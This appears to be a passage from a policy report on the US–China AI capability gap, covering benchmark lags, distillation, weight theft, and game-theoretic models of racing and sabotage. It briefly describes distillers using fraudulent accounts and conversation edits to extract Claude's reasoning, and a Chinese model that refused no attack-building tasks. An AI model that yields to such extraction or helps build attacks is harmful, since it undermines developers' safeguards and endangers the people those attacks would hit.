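| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

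These figures can all be correct and still differ. GLM-5.2 may be better at some tasks than at others, and a lag for "Chinese AI" is an average over the tasks the evaluator picked.

A short time lag can also go with a large score gap. yaroslavvb measures the time since any closed model first reached the follower's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the leading score had jumped to 60 with Claude Fable 5 shortly before GLM-5.2 arrived, and a recent jump has little effect on the lag in months.

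The measured lag also depends on the date of the test, because a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows by a month every month until its next advance. By CAISI's overall measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind in mid-June. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have been nine months by mid-September. Evaluators usually test new releases, so they tend to measure the lag when it is near its shortest.

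### Familiar tests and new ones

Developers choose which scores to publish, and that choice can change the estimated gap by several months. The results in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with American models two months older, while CAISI's tests put the gap at eight months. The model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, which can explain the difference without any invented scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test.

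CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show where the differences lie. All figures are percentages, and only the last test is secret.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 71 | 66 |
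| Turning browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 78 | 80 |

The models' scores on mathematics and science are close together, partly because they are all near the top of the scale, where scores have to converge. Comparing the odds of success instead of the scores removes most of this effect. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public software test and about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, which CAISI has not published. Both tests involve programming, so the difference suggests that Chinese developers have prepared their models for familiar kinds of problem.

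Secrecy can't explain the whole gap, though, because the two security tests are public and GPT-5.5's odds of success on them are still 2.5 and 3.7 times as high. The Chinese models seem weakest on long or unusual work, whether or not the questions are published.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on separate sets of public and private tests. Public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, evaluators who want to keep their questions private often use Chinese models through third-party servers, which may run them badly and exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoids this problem by hosting the models itself. It also used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests; GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them.

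Distillation could produce the same pattern. A distilled model may do well on the kinds of questions its developer collected answers to, and much less well on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest attacks. That is plausible, especially since American models on general release refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves a copier fewer answers to collect. But Moonshot may also have spent little effort on attacks, or had too little compute to train the model on long tasks. The test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

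### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Many of the figures given for China's lag are for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and eight points behind on its Capabilities Index. Commentators often read such figures as China's lag because the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, but the comparison leaves out Chinese companies' closed models.

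Leaving out closed Chinese models seems to make little difference so far. On the Arena in March, the best Chinese model was closed, but it led the best open-weight model by only ten points. On Epoch AI's index in May, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the open-weight figures will become a worse guide.

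These index scores also have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6's range, 148 to 159, includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Part of the uncertainty probably affects all models in the same direction, which would make the ranking more reliable than the ranges suggest. Even so, a difference of one month is weak evidence of a real gap.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

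CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind compares only models on general release. It leaves out restricted models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, and models that companies have finished but not released.

How much this matters depends on the task. CAISI later found that Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, on rewriting programs, but 16 points ahead on turning browser flaws into attacks. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 19 points and Mythos Preview by 36. Counting the restricted model therefore nearly doubles the American lead in the field where a lead has the most direct military use.

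The effect on the time lag is easy to work out:

real lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If American companies hold a finished model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, a public lag of six months means a real lag of nine. These delays are hypothetical, since companies rarely say when they finished a model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but companies that publish their weights to win users have less reason to wait. If American companies hold back more models for safety reasons, the public lag will shrink even without extra progress by Chinese companies.

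An American lead in capability does not give America's defenders the same lead over everyone who might attack them. For someone planning a cyberattack, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 may even be more useful in practice than the American models. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the public doesn't get those versions. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. Because it is open-weight, no company can monitor or ban people who run it themselves.

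### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The lag is much shorter than it was at the start of the ChatGPT era. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models using WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. On that test, open-weight models took more than a year to equal GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after four months, though it did not fully catch up.

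Evidence since early 2025 is mixed on whether the gap has narrowed. The largest narrowing appears in a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The analysis uses LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading |
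|---|---|---|
| Arena, best American against best Chinese model | 5 points (February 2025) | 39 points (March 2026) |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) |
| AISI, open-weight models on cyber | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench scores | 15 percent (early 2026) | 3 percent (October 2026) |

The gap that Stanford HAI calls effectively closed was wider than a year before, according to Stanford HAI's own numbers. Epoch AI's change from three months to four is within the margin of error. AISI's figures do suggest a shorter lag on cyber tasks, but AISI warns that they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

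Later results are less favourable to China than Bloomberg's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this October result and a September one on visual reasoning, which tested whether models could understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test too. Neither figure shows that the lag has grown since Epoch AI's estimate of four months, because the tests cover different skills.

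The most recent standings come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published after the autumn's new restrictions on rented chips. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That gap is twice the nine points recorded in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. The new method seems to give lower scores, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 is below GLM-5.2's score in June and the best Chinese model is very unlikely to have got worse. The same article suggests that the lag could reach nine months, a guess about the effect of tighter chip rules and defences against distillation.

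The better tests have given lags of about four to eight months since 2025, with no steady trend. A lag that stays the same for two years is still evidence that Chinese laboratories have kept pace with a very fast field but have not caught up, contrary to both popular stories. Only models trained after the autumn's restrictions took effect will show whether the restrictions change this.

### The other lead: who uses the models

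Qian observes that Americans talk of China "catching up" even though it keeps trailing in evaluations, partly because they mix up frontier capability with things like sales and the popularity of open-weight models. Doing well in one of these doesn't show that a country is doing well in another.

The available figures on adoption are much weaker than those on capability. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in both performance and adoption, but said its models were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by June 2026, out of more than 400 the service sells access to, and that Microsoft was considering Chinese models for its platforms.

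Neither OpenRouter's ranking nor download counts give a national share of AI use. The ranking reflects developers who shop around more than business as a whole. It leaves out, for example, a bank with an OpenAI contract and a factory that runs a Chinese model on its own servers. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, since one download can serve a million people, while a thousand may come from automated tests that nobody acts on.

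The change in what businesses can do with Chinese models is clearer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. If a cheaper model is good enough for such a task, a buyer may not care that a better one exists. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that customers used to choose between low Chinese prices and greater American capability, and that GLM-5.2 reduced this tradeoff.

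Much of the apparent Chinese price advantage comes from comparing a low-priced model with an American flagship. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about $0.28, a 45-fold difference. But American companies also sell small, cheap models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar overall ability, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

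Low prices may not last either. The Business Times cites Bloomberg Intelligence's view that China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in its home market. The industry could still succeed if the government or investors are willing to cover its losses. Users of an open-weight model can also keep running it after its developer goes bankrupt.

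### Whether adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case that it does. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he distinguishes between inventing a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, and diffusion, its adoption throughout an economy. The inventor's early profits come from one industry and tend not to last. The larger gains come when factories, farms and offices reorganise their work around the technology, which usually takes decades.

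Ding therefore argues that the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most, and that it needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in the best model will make little difference to national power. Training workers and helping ordinary companies use last year's models would do more.

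This argument doesn't imply that China will win. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at adopting new technologies across its economy than at producing them, and that observers who look only at inventions overrate the country. Government programmes such as AI+ show that Beijing wants faster adoption, not that it has achieved it. His theory is also about long-run economic growth, so it is less useful for judging what a country could do to a rival in a particular year. And AI could spread faster than electricity did, because companies can use it through computers they already own.

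Supporters of dominance can reply that the most dangerous uses need very few users. A security agency can use a model to find and exploit unknown software flaws even if few of the country's businesses use AI. In cyberattacks, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal even if it made no measurable difference to economic output.

The reply is stronger for attack than for defence. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model could do this despite being six to seven months behind the frontier. To be safe, a country needs its hospitals, banks and power companies to install fixes quickly, which is a problem of adoption. If they don't, the months of warning that a lead provides are worth little.

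Armed forces have to adopt AI too, and slow procurement can erase a lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead, but the American military takes 18 months to put a new model into service and the Chinese military takes nine. The American military would be using models 18 months behind the American frontier. The Chinese military would be only 15 months behind it, counting the six-month gap between the two countries' models and the nine months of procurement. China's forces would therefore have AI three months more advanced, even though American models would still be ahead in laboratory tests.

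## How capabilities reach rivals: the documented routes

Chinese laboratories have stayed four to eight months behind American ones with a small fraction of the compute, partly because a follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. It can read the leader's papers, build on published models, hire the leader's staff, train on the leader's outputs or steal its secrets. Even without these, it can look for a method it knows must exist. A government that wants to lengthen the lead needs to know how much each route contributes and what it would take to close it.

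### Published research

Nearly all current language models, American and Chinese, use a design called the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published a training method called Muon. The Chinese company Moonshot adapted it for large models and reported that it needed only about half the compute of the standard method. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that saving is equivalent to three to four months of growth.

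Companies can close much of this route themselves, and the largest have mostly stopped publishing their best methods. A government would find it harder to silence universities and independent researchers like Jordan. The leader usually has more to lose from open publication, but secrecy would also deprive American laboratories of what they learn from China. Moonshot published its improvements to Muon, and DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model, so American developers could use both.

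### Open-weight models

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for handling military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it against the Chinese army. Meta also correctly described the model as outdated. ChatBIT shows that anyone can take an open-weight model, but it doesn't show that Llama gave China an important military capability.

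Washington could stop future releases of open-weight models, but it could not recall those already released. A ban would achieve less now than it would have in 2023, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and a laboratory learns little from a model weaker than its own. It would also leave Chinese companies to supply everyone who wants open weights.

American policy is moving the other way. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes efforts to strengthen American open-weight models as part of the response to China. If those efforts succeed, Chinese laboratories will again have strong American models to study. The laboratories could also distill these models on their own machines, where no American company could detect it.

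### Movement of staff

The clearest case comes from chipmaking. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court found that Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at TSMC, had passed its trade secrets to Samsung. In 2017 he became joint head of China's SMIC, which began mass production of a much more advanced generation of chips in 2019. Nobody can say how much he contributed to that progress, but practical experience matters a lot in chip factories. In AI, Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its Seed models, one of which was the top Chinese model on the Arena a year later.

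China depends less than it once did on researchers who have studied or worked abroad. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any experience in the United States.

The chip controls of October 2022 partly closed this route by requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. But no American rule can stop a Chinese citizen from going home, and treating Chinese researchers as suspects could send more of them back. According to MacroPolo, an American think tank, people with first degrees from China made up 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American ones. Losing them would probably hurt the United States more than the occasional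 departure does now.

### Distillation

#### What Anthropic reported

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

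Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence.

The laboratories allegedly used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek had it write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria, which produced scores DeepSeek could use to train its own models. It also collected answers that would satisfy Chinese censors on politically sensitive questions. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

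In September Anthropic reported much larger numbers (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026; Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million |
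| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12 million (two weeks in July) |

Some of this growth may come from better detection. The September figures may also include traffic that had little to do with training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its answers. A company that does this is reselling Claude under its own name, though it could also keep the answers as training data.

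#### What the accused and others say

DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some of those models' output. Moonshot has denied the accusation about Kimi K3, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American government's similar claims "pure slander".

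In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials took a milder line. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* includes this account and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

The review is useful because it doesn't rely on Anthropic. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages. These papers show that Chinese developers openly trained on the outputs of American models, but they don't show that any company used fraudulent accounts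 to do it.

Critics also find Anthropic's complaint inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint alongside Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. This is a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it is irrelevant to how much distillation helps China.

#### How much it contributes

American officials make the strongest claims about distillation's importance. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns that "form the core" of their AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

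Anthropic's February figures don't fit the stronger claim well. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent, yet DeepSeek's models have been more prominent in tests of China's best models. But the count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions too. A small set of well-chosen answers can also be more useful than a large, careless one.

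ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would lag by 13 to 14 months if they did not closely follow the leaders. The lag is now about six or seven months, so all forms of following together save them around seven months. That is a rough upper limit on the time saved by distillation, which is only one form of following.

Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs chips to train and run the result. Anthropic concludes that chip controls and defences against distillation reinforce each other. This is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in Congress believing it.

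#### The American response and its costs

In a memo, the White House accused foreign entities, principally in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American AI models, and offered to share information with American companies. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on distillation. Distillation is legal, but Anthropic wants Congress to declare "distillation attacks" illegal. By mid-October the administration had not put any of the accused companies on its export blacklist over distillation, so American companies were doing most of the work to prevent it.

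Their defences seem to be having some effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. The new limits on rented chips could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

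Such a delay would lengthen the lead less than it might seem. If a laboratory releases once a year instead of twice, but gets equally close to the frontier each time, it is on average only three months further behind. The national lag grows even less if other Chinese laboratories release models in between.

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, a source told Reuters. A company that invests heavily in its defences may therefore only divert the copying to a competitor. Rivals can keep distilling American models until every American laboratory with a strong enough model protects it about equally well.

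Defences against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic has introduced a feature that stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers used such changes to extract Claude's reasoning. It has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, since distillers often exploited the programmes meant for them. Companies can go further and hide more of a model's reasoning, but this makes it harder for honest users to see why the model made a mistake.

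### Theft of weights and trade secrets

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while involved with technology companies in China. The case shows that an insider can take valuable designs even from a sophisticated technology company. There is no public evidence that his files helped anyone build a competitive model.

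*The New York Times* later reported that an outside hacker had also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The best-known loss was the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

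A rival that stole a model's weights would match that model at once, without the safeguards or delays of distillation. It would avoid the whole cost of training but would still need chips to run the model. It would not automatically learn how to build the next one, so its advantage would fade unless it also stole the methods or used the model to do research. A single theft could still matter a great deal if the stolen model was powerful enough to speed up all later research.

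Companies can make theft harder but probably can't rule it out. RAND's 2024 study concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Strict security also slows the leader down, because fewer employees can work with the best models, researchers can't freely move code between machines, and some recruits will prefer a company with fewer restrictions. For a strategy that depends on the lead, strict security is still easier to justify than a ban on publication, because the leader gains nothing when its work is stolen.

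### Independent rediscovery

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, it kept the training method secret and hid the model's full chain of reasoning. But the release showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1 is the best example of a laboratory independently reaching a result that a rival had shown to be possible.

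This knowledge saves a follower many failed experiments. Suppose the leader tries ten approaches, each needing the same compute, and one works. If the announcement lets the follower rule out eight of them, it has at most two left to test. Without stealing or copying anything, the follower then needs at most a fifth of the compute the leader used for its experiments.

The follower also benefits from waiting, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, though researchers disagree about how quickly. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it falls by a factor of about six a year, with wide uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested a factor of 16 to 60. The table shows what these rates would mean for a laboratory with an eleventh of the leader's compute and a fixed budget.

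| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after one year | Time to match the leader's model |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 17 percent of the original | 16 months |
| 16-fold | 6 percent | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 percent | 7 months |

These rates describe how quickly followers reach a level that someone else has already reached, which may be faster than the frontier advances. They also combine rediscovery with distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's answers. The small model looks very efficient if the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. Stopping distillation would slow followers considerably if it explains much of the difference between sixfold and 60-fold, but would make much less difference if most of the fall comes from better algorithms and data that laboratories find for themselves.

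A leader can delay rediscovery only by hiding that something works. It would have to keep the product off the market and stay quiet about it, and so give up the revenue that pays for its next chips. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview hid the model's outputs from most people, but every rival could still learn from the announcement what such a model could do.

### Whether closing the illicit routes would give a lead of 12 to 24 months

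Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of this size by stopping both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls, but it offers no calculation to support this. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic published the claim while Trump was in China and Congress was debating chip controls.

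At the 11-to-1 compute ratio that Anthropic cites, China would be at least 12 months behind only if its effective compute grew no more than 11-fold a year, and at least 24 months behind only if it grew no more than 3.3-fold. If tighter controls limited China's raw compute to doubling each year, its methods could improve up to 5.5-fold a year with a 12-month lag, but only about 1.7-fold with a 24-month lag.

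The first limit is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of sixfold, so a lead of about 12 months is plausible if the controls work well. The second limit is far below that estimate, and MIRI's figures are higher than Epoch AI's. A 24-month lead would require China to lose most of the benefit of published research and its own discoveries, as well as distillation. At a compute ratio of 50 to 1, however, China's methods could improve about 3.5-fold a year and China would still be two years behind.

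Even if the illicit routes were closed, capabilities would still reach rivals through published papers, open weights, returning staff and rediscovery. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities, like other software, spread too quickly for any country to gain a durable lead. He cites a gap in scores between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, and a closed model can't be freely copied like ordinary software. The remaining routes make a very long lead unlikely, but a lead longer than today's would still be possible.

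Chinese companies may also start to keep more of their methods and models to themselves. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open source, although Z.ai and Moonshot both released strong open-weight models that summer. A full move to closed models would prevent smaller Chinese laboratories from building on their larger competitors' weights, which could slow them down. It would also deprive American developers of useful models and methods, while Chinese companies could still learn from American companies.

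The change could matter more for other countries and for criminals, who now get capable models soon after China's leading laboratories do because those laboratories publish them. If the laboratories stopped publishing, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly beyond the United States and China, even if the American lead over China did not grow.

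## Strategic theory and simulation games: how rivals respond and when a leader should bargain

A rival that is behind can respond peacefully by copying the leader. It can also cut corners to go faster, sabotage the leader's projects, attack before the leader becomes too strong, or negotiate. Its choice depends partly on what it expects the leader to do with the lead. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, and their theories explain why even a leader with good intentions can provoke a dangerous response.

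### The security dilemma

States have no government above them, so each has to look after its own safety. When one state arms because it is afraid, its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms as well. The first state then has to spend even more to be as safe as before. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. The political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950.

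In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis explained that the security dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then protect itself without threatening anyone. It is also mild when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortress walls, for example, don't frighten the neighbours, because they can't be used to invade.

AI does badly on the second test. The same data centre can be used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks, and a satellite image would look the same for either use. Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox so that the browser's developers could fix them, but an attacker could have used the same list. The result on the first test is less clear, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders if their country fixes flaws quickly, but otherwise it helps attackers.

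Herz and Jervis were mainly concerned with states that misread each other, but a Chinese official could read American policy correctly and still find it threatening. The White House openly seeks unchallenged dominance, and Amodei's entente strategy would isolate adversaries until they gave up. Better communication can calm fears that come from misunderstanding, but it can't do much about fear of a stated aim.

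### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that know how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In 1995 James Fearon gave several reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that states hide their real strength and bluff about it. Another is that a state may be unable to credibly promise to keep an agreement once it becomes stronger. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if neither side has any secrets.

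Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. If the weaker state attacks today, it can expect to win 40, or 30 after its losses. Once the stronger state has better AI, the weaker state could expect to win only 10. The stronger state would then get 80 from a war (90 minus 10), so it would never concede more than 20 to avoid one. The weaker state can therefore expect 30 by attacking now, or at most 20 by waiting.

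Both states would be better off if the stronger one promised 35 and kept its word. But nothing would force it to keep its word after the shift, and the weaker state knows this. In general, a preventive attack is rational when the fall in the weaker state's prospects (here 30) is greater than the two states' combined losses from a war (here 20).

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that states almost always do better to wait than to attack. The exception is a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent or its independence if it waits. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such a state might accept the risk of nuclear escalation. Its choice depends on what its leaders believe, so fear of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage could start a war even if such an advantage is technically impossible.

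The expected change in power is therefore more dangerous than the present lead. China has been four to eight months behind since 2025 and has not attacked American data centres. It might react differently to a convincing announcement that AI was about to take over AI research and leave China years behind. Supporters of dominance give Beijing more reason to prevent a runaway advantage when they argue convincingly that one is coming.

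### Racing and safety

A rival that rules out an attack can still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to show how the choice looks to people who favour racing. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3.

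The points only rank the outcomes, and they leave out the added risk of disaster, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider large. If that risk lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to below 3, a country should race only if it expects the other to race. The outcome then depends on what each side believes the other will do, and diplomacy could influence those beliefs.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single encounter between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both sides to sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated encounters or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the situation less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish cheating, but that threat may not deter a player who expects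 to win so completely that nobody can punish it afterwards.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

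When the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the top two. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up.
2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The runner-up therefore overtakes whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

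The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. For example, if full safety would slow the leader by twelve months and it is six months ahead, Δ is 0.5. With enmity of 1, the leader takes half the precautions and has an even chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can take every precaution.

In this model, doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. Anthropic is right that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, but a policy that increases the lead from three months to six does not improve safety if it also doubles the enmity. Export controls could increase both the lead and the enmity, and nobody has measured their effect on enmity.

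Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information can increase the danger, because teams that know they are evenly matched cut safety almost to nothing. Adding teams can increase it too, which matters because American companies race each other as well as China. The model is very simple. It has one prize, no bargaining and no theft, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down, although real customers will sometimes pay more for a reliable product.

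### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner lasting superiority. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. A threatened state would start with spying and covert interference, and could escalate to overt cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. They argue that because each side's projects are vulnerable, each should hesitate to bid for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction of nuclear strategy.

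On this account, a rival has two reasons to act. It would be at the leader's mercy if the bid for dominance succeeded, and it would share in the disaster if the leader lost control of its AI. An American promise of good behaviour would address only the first reason.

#### Whether a rival would know when to act

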